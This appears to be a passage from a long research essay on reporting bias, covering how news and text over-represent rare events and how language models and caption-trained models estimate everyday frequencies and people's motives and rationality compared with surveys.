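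Politics also has a large effect on the answers. In 2024, under a Democratic president, 90% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats said that crime had risen. By November 2026, under a Republican president, 35% of Republicans and 45% of Democrats said so, according to Asher (2026), in *Americans’ Perceptions Of Crime Are Starting to Reflect Reality*. Changes in crime or crime reporting could not explain such large shifts in opposite directions. The Marshall Project (2025), a news organisation that covers criminal justice, describes the same reversal in earlier years, with Republicans more pessimistic under Obama and Biden, and Democrats under Bush and Trump.

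In the 2026 poll, 46% of Americans said that crime had risen, the lowest share since 2001. Asher takes this as a sign that people are starting to notice the decline in crime, though he adds that the change comes largely from Republicans. Some Republicans may have looked at the figures, but Democrats became more pessimistic while crime was falling, so the poll is weak evidence that the public is learning.

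### Whether the news causes the fear

A more direct way to study the influence of news is to compare people who follow it closely with people who don't. In January 2024, Pew Research Center asked 5,146 American adults how often they got news about local crime and how concerned they were that crime would affect them or their families. Of those who often got it, 33% were extremely or very concerned, compared with 19% of those who sometimes did and 10% of those who rarely or never did.

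Cultivation theory, which the communication researcher George Gerbner began to develop at the University of Pennsylvania in the late 1960s, holds that people who watch a lot of television gradually come to believe the world resembles what they see on it. To test this, researchers ask about something that television portrays differently from official figures, such as the chance of being involved in violence in a given week, and check whether heavy viewers are more likely than light viewers to give the answer that matches television. Gerbner's group also reported that heavy viewers were more inclined to agree that most people just look out for themselves, and called this the "mean world" syndrome. A value learner could easily make the same mistake, because the mistake concerns the motives of ordinary people as well as the murder rate.

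The effect is small. Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan (2021), in *Television, Continuity, and Change*, combined five decades of these studies and found an average correlation of about 0.11 between viewing and beliefs, which means viewing accounts for about 1% of the variation in beliefs. Supporters of the theory reply that almost everyone watches some television, so comparing heavy and light viewers misses any effect it has on both. This is a fair point, but it also makes the larger effect hard to test. Much of the research also measures television viewing in general, including detective dramas, so it is only indirect evidence about news.

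Even a small correlation between television viewing and fear of crime may not be causal. Doob and Macdonald (1979), in *Television Viewing and Fear of Victimization*, surveyed people in four areas of Toronto: one high-crime and one low-crime area downtown, and one of each in the suburbs. After controlling for actual crime in each area, they found no overall relationship between television viewing and fear. People in dangerous neighbourhoods may stay in and watch more television in the evening, and they also have good reason to be afraid. Gerbner's group answered that the relationship persisted in the high-crime area downtown, where television would confirm what residents already saw around them.

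Pew's figures are open to the same objection, since people who live where burglaries are common have more reason both to follow crime news and to worry about crime. Pew itself warns that worry may lead people to crime news instead of the other way round. The surveys are consistent with news making people more afraid, but they can't show how large the effect is.

### What people do when they know about the selection

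Experiments can separate these explanations, because the experimenter decides what people see and what they know about how it was chosen. The simplest approach is to warn people about the distortion. In the last part of *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, the researchers told 30 students that publicity and vivid memories can distort judgments about causes of death, and asked them to avoid this. These students did no better than students who had not been warned.

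The researchers then showed other students 19 answers from the earlier experiment, told them that every one was badly wrong, and invited them to improve on it. About half also read an explanation, with worked examples, of how media coverage might have caused the errors. Those who read the explanation got closer to the truth 54% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't.

Students learned from the warning that the news exaggerates some causes of death, but not by how much. Like the analyst of the village newspaper, a student who suspects she has heard too much about homicide still has to decide whether to divide her estimate by 2 or by 200.

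In *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), the economist Benjamin Enke asked participants to estimate an unknown average from a series of numbers. The source shared numbers selectively, depending on whether they agreed with the participant's first impression, but participants had enough information to correct for this. Suppose the full set is 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, which averages 100. Someone who first sees 130 and then receives only the other numbers above 100 will see 110, 130 and 150, which average 130. If she knows that three numbers are missing and that each was 50, 70 or 90, she can assume that each was about 70 and correct her estimate to 100.

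A substantial fraction of Enke's participants averaged only the numbers they could see. His further experiments suggested that many of them never thought of the missing numbers, and that people made this mistake more often when the problem was more complicated. The daily news is far more complicated than six numbers, and nobody tells readers how many stories are missing.

People draw better inferences from a selected sample when the selection is simple and someone describes it to them. In *Selective Sampling and Inductive Inference*, Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019) showed people identical sets of animals that shared an unfamiliar property, but gave different explanations of how the animals had been chosen. For example, the sample might be twenty small birds that all have a certain substance in their blood. If the scientists tested only small birds, the sample gives no information about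 large ones, which may well have the substance too. If the scientists tested all sorts of birds and showed only those with the substance, the absence of large birds suggests that large birds lack it. In all four experiments, people were less willing to extend the property to other kinds of animal when they believed that the sample had been selected for having it.

So people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence when they know how it was selected, and they can even learn from what is missing. But Hayes and colleagues told participants the selection rule, whereas newspaper readers have to work it out for themselves and keep applying it to thousands of stories over many years.

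### Expecting speakers to say something unusual

In conversation, people seem to apply a rule about how speakers select what to say, without being told one. In *This better be interesting*, Rohde, Hoek and colleagues (2022) introduced participants to characters such as Liam, a man from the US, and his neighbour Rebecca. Participants completed a sentence about how many T-shirts Liam has by choosing between a typical number, such as 21, and a higher one, such as 29. In one version Rebecca thinks that Liam has this many T-shirts, and in the other she announces it.

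Participants chose the higher number more often when Rebecca announced it. They also chose it more often when she mentioned the T-shirts unprompted than when someone had asked about them. This suggests that people expect a speaker who volunteers a fact to have an unusual one. A third experiment found a slight further increase when Rebecca stood up and told everyone at a conference instead of telling one person, but the fourth did not replicate it.

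Rohde and colleagues explain the results with the same arithmetic as in the village newspaper example. Fewer men own 29 T-shirts than own 21, but their neighbours have more reason to mention the larger number.

The effects were small. Across the experiments, participants chose the higher number between 42% and 55% of the time, perhaps because the two numbers were fairly close together or because every version had a narrator telling them about someone's T-shirts. More importantly, the participants were predicting what Rebecca would say from what they knew about T-shirts. A newspaper reader reasons in the opposite direction, from what people say to what the world is like. Someone might expect the news to be about unusual events and still overestimate how common those events are, as the students in the 1978 warning experiment perhaps did.

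Together, these experiments suggest that people understand that speakers and sources choose what to report, and can correct for it when the selection rule is clear and the arithmetic is easy. They often fail when they have to remember what is missing or estimate how much is missing. The German and Swiss estimates of causes of death were better than this might suggest, probably because people could use their acquaintances as a second sample instead of having to correct the one they got from the news.

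### What a machine with only text is missing

A machine that has only text cannot observe ordinary life directly. It can read about it in diaries, letters and forum posts, but in each case someone decided that the day was worth writing about. A human reader who walks home safely has evidence about her neighbourhood even if she never mentions the walk to anyone, whereas the machine gets such evidence only if somebody writes it down.

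A machine could correct for distorted coverage of causes of death, because the text it learns from also contains official statistics and comparisons such as the one by Our World in Data. It could do much the same for crime. But it couldn't look up how often people keep small promises or let a rude remark pass, which human readers know roughly because they live among other people. The machine therefore has no second sample to check the news against for the kind of conduct that a value learner most needs to know about.

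Some human weaknesses may not carry over to machines either. If Enke's participants neglected the missing numbers because the problem overloaded them, a machine with more memory might not make the same mistake. Its designers could build it to estimate how likely each kind of source is to report each kind of event, and to apply those estimates consistently across millions of articles. It would still need some outside information to make the estimates. It also has no party loyalty of its own, but it will have been trained on a great deal of writing by people who do.

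A machine might also acquire the expectations that Rohde and colleagues found even if it doesn't understand why people speak. The researchers could not rule out that their participants had only noticed which kinds of statement tend to follow words like "announced". A system trained to predict text could learn the same pattern. It would then be good at predicting what Rebecca will say about Liam's T-shirts, but could still be wrong about how many T-shirts most people own.

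## Whether text statistics and language models reproduce reporting bias

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) uses the term reporting bias for the gap between how often people write about something and how often it happens. It reports that "murdered" appears 2,843,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. A program that estimated how often people do things from these counts would rank murder as more common than breathing.

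Builders of programs that mined text for general knowledge usually assumed that the more often a claim appeared, the more likely it was to be true. This works up to a point. A program called Knext extracted the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun 327 times, and the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth only 126 times. But it also extracted the claim that a person may have eyes almost a million times, and the claim that a person may have a spleen fewer than 1,600 times. Cyc, a database of common sense that people built largely by hand, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone it contained from that period was.

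Language models do more than count words, so they might avoid such mistakes. Researchers have tested this since 2020, and the results depend on the model's size, the kind of fact and how they question the model.

### Counts of words and counts of events

Travel is the easiest of Gordon and Van Durme's examples to check, because governments count crashes. In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed about once every 122,000 miles and aeroplanes about once every 80 million. Yet the web text mentions plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes. There were 83 plane crashes that year and 101,474 motorcycle crashes, so the average plane crash received roughly 2,700 times as many mentions as the average motorcycle crash. This figure is rough because people also write about crashes in other years and countries. Still, it is of the same order as the village newspaper's 5,000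 to 1 bias towards violence.

"Was late" appears 15 times as often as "was on time". If people are on time nine times out of ten, a late arrival is about 140 times as likely as a punctual one to be written about. The true ratio may be lower, because the count presumably includes sentences such as "it was late", which refer to the time of day.

The size of the distortion, and sometimes its direction, depends on the method of counting. A count of "breathed" leaves out "inhaled" and "exhaled", though all three together still appear far less often than "murdered". Knext extracted more claims that a person may breathe than that a person may murder, because it discarded any claim about murder that didn't mention a victim.

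### What speakers leave out

One of the two reasons Gordon and Van Durme give for the distortion is that speakers omit the obvious. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in conversation follow a maxim of quantity, saying as much as the listener needs and no more. So people don't usually say "the man with two legs", or add that a suicide bomber died.

The other reason is that people talk about what interests them, even when it isn't surprising. Reports of a forest fire mention the houses that burned but seldom the chipmunks. Few people would write about a scratch on someone's left arm, even if it was unusual. Newspaper editors apply similar preferences much more strictly. Gordon and Van Durme expect the bias to differ between newspapers, fiction and encyclopaedias.

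For value learning, the omission of the obvious may be the more serious problem. An interest in burned houses at least shows that people care about houses, but speakers have least reason to state the assumptions that are most widely shared. A value learner could hardly start without knowing that people do things for reasons, such as to get food or pleasure or to avoid suffering, yet Gordon and Van Durme give this as an example of knowledge that hardly ever appears in text.

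They suggest looking for such knowledge in what speakers take for granted. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people normally have two legs. "I hadn't slept in days" describes a failed expectation, which implies that people normally sleep every day. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" likewise implies that dropped glasses often break.

The method seems well suited to norms. Someone who complains that a guest "didn't even say thank you" reveals that guests usually say it and that they ought to. But the complaint doesn't show whether 70% or 99% of guests say thank you, and it doesn't distinguish what people expect from what they approve of. People also write selectively about what they take for granted. Gordon and Van Durme found many more references to a "plane that crashed" than to a "plane that landed". They therefore also proposed using evidence from outside the text, such as people's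 ratings of how common things are, or video of ordinary activities.

They thought some programs don't need the true frequencies. A program that analyses grammar, for example, needs data on how often "cat" is the subject of "meow", not on how often cats meow.

### The first tests of language models

A language model can assign probability to a sentence that nobody has written, so it might fill in what people leave out. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested this on BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, which were leading models at the time but are tiny by current standards. They gave the models incomplete sentences such as "The person is ___", recorded the probability of each verb, and compared these probabilities with estimates, mostly from American statistics, of how often each thing happens to a person in a lifetime.

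The models gave some probability to every action, including those missing from the word counts, and estimated a few common ones, such as blinking and eating, more accurately than the counts did. But they did worse on breathing and thinking, and exaggerated rare events such as dying even more than the counts did. Shwartz and Choi measured the overall mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of proportions agree. It was 2.94 for the word counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for BERT and GPT-2, so all three models matched real-life frequencies less closely than the word counts did.

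The models' errors seem to have depended on their training text. BERT's most probable verbs after "The person" were "wins" and "died". Shwartz and Choi suggest that it overestimated how often people die because it had trained on Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people. RoBERTa, which had trained on web pages, overestimated the frequency of newsworthy events such as being murdered or arrested.

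They concluded that the models amplified the bias in their training text. However, they took the word counts from Google's collection of web text, not from the text the models had trained on. A model that matched the proportions in Wikipedia could appear to amplify a bias that was already in Wikipedia.

A deeper problem with the test is that a language model's probabilities describe text rather than events. People rarely write "The person is breathing", so a perfect model of English would give that sentence a low probability even if it also contained accurate information about lungs. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss. If a prompt states that somebody always reports the result, the model's probabilities for the next words should match the coin's. Without that guarantee, they may also reflect which results people bother to report. Shwartz and Choi accept that the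 scores aren't frequencies, but note that researchers often use them as a proxy for plausibility.

Their other tests, in which models continued short stories, show why the difference matters in practice. In one story, a man turns on a tap. One model continued with water running in a steady stream, but the largest version of GPT-2, using one method of choosing words, continued with the man's blood spraying everywhere. In another story, a man received a parking ticket, and two versions of GPT-2 had him arrested. These are reasonable guesses about what a writer might put next, because a story in which the water simply runs is dull, but they would make an assistant bad at planning someone's morning.

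Shwartz and Choi also tried a version of Gordon and Van Durme's remedy. The models had to choose the more plausible of two outcomes, for example whether a girl who finds a bug in her cereal loses her appetite or pours milk in the bowl. The researchers added statements about failed expectations, such as "Yet, somehow she did not lose her appetite", and checked which one the model assigned the highest probability. This usually made the results worse, because the models gave too little weight to the word "not". For example, they associated onions with watering eyes, so they gave a high score to a sentence in which a cook ran out of onions and yet, for some reason, did not cry.

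### The colour of bananas

Colours make a cleaner test than actions because researchers can ask people what colour things usually are. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) had online workers rate how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of 11 colours, then compared the ratings with text. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" appears more than four times as often as "yellow banana".

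Writers in the same collection follow Grice's maxim. They put a colour before an object's name about 20% of the time when the object can be any colour, as a car can, but only about 6% of the time when it has one typical colour, as a carrot does. For objects with one typical colour, choosing the colour that appears most often before the noun gives the correct colour 44% of the time. The best text-only model that Paik and colleagues tested scored 43%, and the models' answers were closer to the distorted proportions in text than to people's ratings.

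A year later, larger models did much better on the same objects. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) tested models with up to 540 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), compared with 1.5 billion for the largest model in the earlier comparison. With five worked examples in the prompt, the largest version of Google's PaLM named the most typical colour for 64.9% of all objects, while the counts from books did so for 36.3%. On objects with one typical colour, the largest version of GPT-3 scored 82%.

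As PaLM grew, its answers also came to resemble people's ratings more than the counts from books. Between the smallest and largest versions, the correlation with people's ratings rose from 0.53 to 0.66, while the correlation with the counts from books fell slightly, from 0.62 to 0.60. Liu and colleagues infer that very large models can overcome a basic form of reporting bias. Paik and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, but the two papers hardly conflict, because Paik and colleagues tested only small models, and the models of similar size that Liu and colleagues tested scored below the counts from books.

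The wording of the question mattered almost as much as the size of the model. Without the five examples, the largest PaLM scored only 42.6%, and rewording the question raised the largest GPT-3's score from 55.5% to 62.2%. The five examples probably helped PaLM use information it had already learned, by showing that the question was about what things are usually like, since so few examples can't teach a model the colours of hundreds of other objects.

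Liu and colleagues considered less impressive explanations for their result. They had counted only colours that appear directly before a noun, but a writer might take a whole paragraph to explain that ripe bananas are yellow. A large model may simply be better at using such passages. It may also have learned that writers use "most", which appeared in the prompt, to describe what is typical. Either ability would still be useful. A model that could tell "most bananas are yellow" from "he ate a green banana" would have learned to give general statements more weight than anecdotes.

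However, a model only has to rank one colour first to name the most typical one, and it could do that while badly misjudging how often bananas are green. Similarly, a model might correctly predict that most people don't steal but be unable to estimate whether one person in ten does or one in a thousand.

### Unlikely events and impossible ones

Reporting bias should make it harder to tell common acts from rare ones using text than to tell possible acts from impossible ones, because people write a lot about unlikely events but seldom about impossible ones. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, found that five models did worse on the first comparison than on the second. They gave each model pairs of sentences with the same words in a different order and checked whether it assigned the higher probability to the more plausible one.

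When one of the sentences was usually impossible, as in "The laptop bought the teacher", the models were right for 93% to 98% of the pairs. When it was merely unlikely, as in "The boy tutored the nanny", they were right for 74% to 84%. Human participants' average ratings matched the researchers' labels for all of the first kind of pair and 95% of the second. Larger models did better on the unlikely events, but even the largest, with 30 billion parameters, did worse than people.

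Kauf and colleagues offer reporting bias as one explanation, and some of the mistakes seem to fit. Three of the five models gave "The child scolded the principal" a higher probability than "The principal scolded the child", and a child scolding a principal is more newsworthy. But four of the five also gave a higher probability to a tour guide chasing a lion than to a lion chasing a tour guide, and both of those events are newsworthy. The researchers point to other causes, including unusual spelling and the grammar of the sentences. "Bought" normally needs a living buyer, so a model can learn to give a low probability to a laptop buying something from how the verb works, while no such rule excludes a boy tutoring his nanny.

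The probabilities that language models give sentences also depend heavily on wording. When Kauf and colleagues replaced the words in sentences with near-synonyms, people's ratings of the two versions correlated at 0.90. The models' scores for the two versions correlated at between 0.27 and 0.56.

In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on 35 newer models and found the same gap between the unlikely and the impossible. They then made the test harder by pairing an impossible sentence that contained a related word with a possible one that contained an unrelated word. One pair was "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake", where "brake" is related to "car", and the same sentence with "explorer" in place of "brake". Every model gave the impossible sentence a higher probability in at least half of such pairs. In a separate set of models,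 neither more parameters nor more training raised performance on this comparison above chance.

Such results make it risky to treat a raw sentence probability as a measure of how common an act is, because a high probability may reflect a familiar pair of words. Michaelov and colleagues deliberately tested only pretrained models because they wanted to know what the models use in prediction rather than how well they answer questions. A current assistant would have no trouble saying whether a brake can issue a parking ticket.

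Word frequency can also affect judgments that should not depend on it. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) reports that models judging whether one statement follows from another make more mistakes when the frequency pattern is misleading. Extra training on this task made the models more sensitive to frequency.

### What captions leave out

In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from captioned images, and tested whether more data makes up for what people omit when they describe pictures. For example, someone who posts a photograph is more likely to write "at the game today!" than to say that it shows 37 people standing behind a field.

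They predicted from Grice's maxims and related linguistic theory that captions would usually leave out four kinds of information. Caption writers rarely say which object is to the left of which, because the reader seldom needs to know. They write "a group of cats" instead of counting them. They don't mention that a picture contains no parrots. And they don't say that a ball in mid-air was thrown a moment ago or is about to fall.

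The researchers searched several collections of captions for words such as "left of", "six", "not" and "before", then checked samples by hand to see how many described something of that kind in the picture. In LAION, a collection of about two billion captions from the web, they estimated that 0.1% of captions described a spatial relation, 0.1% a negation, 0.2% an order in time and 1.7% a count. By comparison, 3.2% contain the word "black".

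They then gave models multiple-choice questions about pictures. OpenCLIP models, which were trained on LAION to match captions to images, did little better than guessing on spatial relations and time. They answered only about 12% of negation questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%, because they tended to ignore the word "not". They did best on counting, which was also the most common of the four in the captions. Pairs of human experts answered every question correctly.

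To test whether scale would help, Kamath and colleagues compared 32 versions of OpenCLIP that differed in size, number of training captions and length of training. Scale didn't improve results on spatial relations or time, and barely improved them on negation. It helped with counting, but so slowly that matching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computing. Adding captions translated from other languages didn't help overall. The researchers take this as evidence that speakers of every language omit the same things, but results from one model are weak support for such a broad claim.

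Changing what they asked people to write was much more effective. They had people caption 100 photographs under four sets of instructions. Three came from existing datasets: COCO, which asks for a general description, and LLaVA and PixMo, which both ask for the number and position of objects. The researchers wrote the fourth, which asks for all four kinds of information. The table gives the percentage of captions that contained each kind.

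| Instructions | Spatial relations | Counts | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| LLaVA | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| PixMo | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| Kamath and colleagues | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

People supplied most of what the instructions asked for and little else. When the researchers required captions of at least 50 words under the COCO instructions, people wrote roughly twice as much about positions and numbers, but still nothing about negation or time.

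The researchers couldn't afford to collect a full training set this way, so they ran a smaller experiment on counting. They trained an existing model further on 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. This matched the share of captions with counts that their instructions had produced, although the counting examples came from an existing dataset. The model's accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after training on the same amount of ordinary data, about 7% of which involved counting. This shows that the mix of data matters even when the quantity stays the same, but the gain was small and left the model far behind people.

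Some commercial models did much better. OpenAI's o1 scored about 97% on spatial relations and time, though only 65% on negation. The companies don't disclose their training data, so outsiders can't tell whether scale, better captions or something else was responsible. The newest models in the study date from 2024, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Its finding about what people leave out of captions should hold for longer, because the way people write captions hasn't changed.

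### Why scale helped with colours and not with captions

Liu and colleagues found that larger models overcame reporting bias, but Kamath and colleagues found that they didn't. The most obvious explanation is that the training data included the relevant facts in the first study but not in the second. "Yellow banana" may be less common than "green banana", but books do say that bananas are yellow, and a larger model can make better use of those statements. If nobody wrote down the colour of bananas, more text of the same kind would not help.

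Coverage can't be the whole explanation, though. Even 0.1% of two billion captions is about two million that describe where things are. Kamath and colleagues mention another likely cause. In training, OpenCLIP only has to match each caption with the right image from a batch. If a caption says that a cat is to the left of a dog, the cat and the dog are usually enough to find the picture, so the model has little reason to use "left of" even though the caption includes it.

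The researchers also point out that colours are easier to learn than relations. Black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, so a model can learn "black" from one and apply it to the other, but a scene before a game looks nothing like a scene before an exam. The tests also differ in that Liu and colleagues asked for a fact about bananas in general, while Kamath and colleagues asked about a picture the model had to examine. OpenCLIP is also far smaller than PaLM, so the captions study can't rule out an improvement at PaLM's size.

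Scale therefore seems to help when text somewhere states the general fact and the prompt makes clear that the question is about what is typical. More data doesn't correct the proportions in the record, as the large vaccination surveys showed, and it can't supply what nobody wrote. Some facts about human conduct are written down, such as official murder rates, but text includes no count of how often people let a rude remark pass. A large model would have to piece together an answer from advice columns, novels and complaints.

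Kamath and colleagues' remedy might work better for such cases. People rarely mention that a colleague was polite, but they probably would if a researcher asked them to describe every encounter they had at work. However, developers would have to know what to ask for, since the captions contained little that the instructions hadn't requested.

### Tests of current models

There seem to be few published tests of how accurately the models of 2025 and 2026 estimate the frequency of human acts or risks. A simple test would repeat the 1978 study of 41 causes of death with a current model in place of the students. The model might score well only because it had memorised the official figures, so a better test would also cover conduct that has no well-known statistics. Researchers would need to collect their own counts of such conduct, perhaps from people who keep diaries of their daily activities.

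Several recent studies come close to testing this. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three models on biases that psychologists have found in people. For example, they asked the models for an estimate with and without first asking whether the answer was above or below 80%. On questions of this general kind, the models' answers moved by an average of 3 to 8 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Instructions to avoid the bias slightly reduced accuracy, much as warnings failed to help the students in 1978. But the test measures how easily a model's estimate shifts, not whether the estimate was right to begin with.

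Reporting bias also affects how models describe people. Writers tend to mention a characteristic when it differs from what they consider normal. *Introducing MARB* (Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez, 2025) found signs of the same tendency in how language models treat marginalised groups, especially when it took gender into account. A model that mentions one doctor's disability but never mentions that another doctor isn't disabled has learned something about whom writers regard as the default. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) tested frontier models on how acceptable everyday behaviour is in different societies, not on how common it is.

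Some evidence suggests that frequency in text can affect what a model scores as good. Developers fit reward models to people's judgments and use them in post-training to score a chatbot's answers. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examined how ten reward models scored single-word answers to questions about what is best, greatest or worst. More common words tended to get higher scores in all ten models when the question asked what is best, and in seven when it asked what is worst.

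Positive words are more common in English, which could explain part of this. After the researchers adjusted for how positive each word was, the effect remained in only two of the ten models for "best", but in five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". They suspect it comes from the pretrained models on which developers build reward models. The result concerns words and not acts, so it doesn't show that a reward model would approve of lying because people often write about it. But it suggests that post-training on people's judgments may not fully remove the influence of how often something appears in text.

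## How language models' picture of ordinary people compares with surveys

In most published comparisons with surveys and experiments, language models describe people as kinder, fairer or more rational than the human data suggest. A model that treated news coverage as representative should err the other way and overestimate how violent and dangerous people are, like the heavy television viewers in Gerbner's "mean world". There are exceptions to the general pattern, and hardly any of the comparisons examine how often people actually do something wrong.

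### Why people blow the whistle

One of the most direct tests is about malice. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, gave models a story about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided. In different versions, the doctor keeps quiet, or reports the fraud within the clinic, to the authorities or to the press. In earlier research, two samples totalling 867 people had rated his possible motives on a six-point scale. Wu and Shi had Gemma 4 12B, a small model whose internal workings researchers can inspect, rate the same motives while playing 200 simulated respondents for each version.

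When the doctor reported the fraud, Gemma rated his concern for others about a point higher than people did, and his self-interest about a point lower. It also rated his desire to harm the colleague lower. Four Claude models, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, differed from people in the same directions, though sometimes only slightly.

The difference also appeared when people and Gemma explained a similar story in their own words. Between 8.5% and 16.3% of people's answers, depending on the version, mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at colleagues, compared with at most 1% of Gemma's. When Wu and Shi added a sentence that gave the whistleblower a grudge, Gemma mentioned such a motive in 55% to 93% of its answers. Gemma can evidently recognise spite, but it rarely attributes spite to people when the story gives no reason for it, whereas someone who had learned about people from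 crime reports might do so more often.

Gemma judged those who kept quiet more harshly than people did. It rated the silent doctor lower for duty and for concern for others. In the second story, it attributed the employee's silence to self-interest every time, compared with 81% of people's answers. Training on news could produce such a sharp contrast between heroes and bystanders, but so could training on fiction or on a developer's idea of good conduct.

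These comparisons use people's opinions of whistleblowers as the benchmark, and nobody measured the motives of real whistleblowers. A model's estimate of their malice may therefore be correct even if it is lower than the survey respondents' estimate.

Wu and Shi also tested whether Gemma was detecting malice that didn't show up in its ratings. They trained probes, which are simple statistical detectors, to estimate from the model's internal activity how strongly it represented each motive. They put these estimates on the same scale as its ratings, with 1 for texts that state the motive outright and 0 for texts that state the opposite one. For self-interest and the wish to harm, the two measures agreed within the margin of error, so there was no sign of unreported malice. For the virtues they didn't agree, and Gemma seems to report more virtue than it represents internally. When the doctor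 reported the fraud within the clinic, for example, the rating for concern for others was 0.79, but the probe's estimate was 0.05.

This doesn't show whether pretraining or post-training is responsible. Post-training can change a model's internal representations as well as its answers, so a weak internal representation of malice could come from either stage.

### Gambles and guessing games

Other researchers have tested whether models expect people to think clearly. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) used records of people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles. Suppose someone can have $5 for certain or a 60% chance of $10. The gamble is worth $6 on average, so a person who always maximised expected value would take it, but many people would prefer the certain $5.

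People's choices correlated with this rule at only 0.48. When GPT-4o predicted those choices after reasoning step by step, its predictions correlated with the rule at 0.94 and with people's actual choices at about 0.61. When asked about monkeys instead, GPT-4o predicted less rational choices, and these predictions were closer to what people had chosen.

The finding depends heavily on how the researchers prompted the models. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's predictions correlated with the rule at only 0.28, and GPT-4 Turbo seemed to ignore the probabilities on some problems. Someone who calculates carefully can also be selfish, so expecting people to calculate well doesn't imply a high opinion of them.

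In a second test, Liu and colleagues had models infer a person's preferences from their choices. GPT-4o's inferences correlated with those of human participants at 0.97. Psychologists already knew that people overestimate one another's rationality, so the model seems to have learned how people think about one another, including this mistake. Liu and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that editing may contribute by removing many of the writers' errors from blog posts, news articles and books before publication. The mistake matters for value learning because a machine that assumes people choose deliberately will mistake habits such as smoking for preferences.

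A guessing game gave a similar result with newer models. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to, say, two-thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, their average will be about 50 and the best guess is about 33. But if the others have worked this out and choose 33, the best guess is about 22, and the same reasoning eventually leads to zero. Real people seldom reason that far, and in the first well-known experiment nobody chose zero.

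In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, play against the kinds of people who had taken part in earlier experiments. The models tended to treat their opponents as more sophisticated than human players did. HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists* adds that they often lost by playing "too smart". But Alekseenko and colleagues also cite a game about requesting money in which models were less sophisticated than people.

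Two studies from January 2026 looked at what models choose for themselves. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that reasoning models maximise expected gains unless instructed otherwise. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that as models became larger or more advanced, their answers to preference questions became more human-like, but the advanced models often answered belief questions rationally. Neither result shows how models expect people to behave, because a model can choose rationally and still predict that people won't.

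The same caution applies to *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026), a review of fifteen studies of models playing strategic games. In most of the studies, the models were fairer or more cooperative than people, or closer to the game-theoretic solution. The review contains few comparable figures. One concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In single-round games, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people.

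Teo argues that models retrieve textbook solutions from their training text, whereas people, with limited time and attention, have to work out what to do. That could explain the models' low numbers in the guessing game, but not their choices in the prisoner's dilemma, where the textbook solution for a single round is betrayal. Those choices would be better explained if the models had learned, from text or post-training, that cooperation is good.

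### Asking for an average, an ideal and a number

A model's idea of what is good may also affect its answers about what people do. *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) tested this with three questions, each in a separate conversation. The first asked for the average number of hours of television a person watches in a day, the second for the ideal number, and the third simply for the number a person watches. The researchers wanted to know whether the third answer would fall on the ideal side of the average.

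An early version of the paper found this pattern in GPT-4 for 24 of 36 quantities, but several of the values look like artefacts, such as a figure of 3.7 calories a day. The published version, *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2025), expanded the test to 500 quantities in ten fields. The questions failed for 10 of these, and GPT-4 gave the same average and ideal for 46 more. Of the remaining 444, the spontaneous number fell on the ideal side of the average for 304, or 68%, compared with about half expected by chance.

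The researchers also invented a hobby, "glubbing", so that GPT-4 couldn't rely on anything it had read about a real activity. They showed GPT-4 how many hours each of 100 people spent glubbing, drawn from a bell curve with an average of 45, and gave each person a grade from A+ to D−. In one version more glubbing earned better grades, in another less did, and in a control version the best grades went to people near the average. GPT-4 then had to state the average and, separately, pick a sample number of hours.

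GPT-4 gave the correct average every time, to within a tenth of an hour, but the sample numbers it chose shifted with the grades. They averaged 45.0 in the control version, 46.7 when more glubbing was better, and 36.5 when less was better, so the shift was much larger downwards than upwards. The sample numbers did not shift significantly when the grades were random or absent.

The result for glubbing looks sound, at least for the models Sivaprasad and colleagues tested. They report that an explicit instruction to avoid the bias didn't remove it, which counts against the objection that GPT-4 reasonably took the grades as a hint because there was no other reason to include them.

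The result for real quantities is harder to interpret. A few people watch television all day and raise the average, so most people watch less than the average. A model that gave a typical person's hours would answer below the average, where the ideal also lies, even if ideals had no influence on it. The glubbing experiment excludes this explanation because it used a bell curve, but many of the 500 real quantities are probably lopsided in the same way as television hours.

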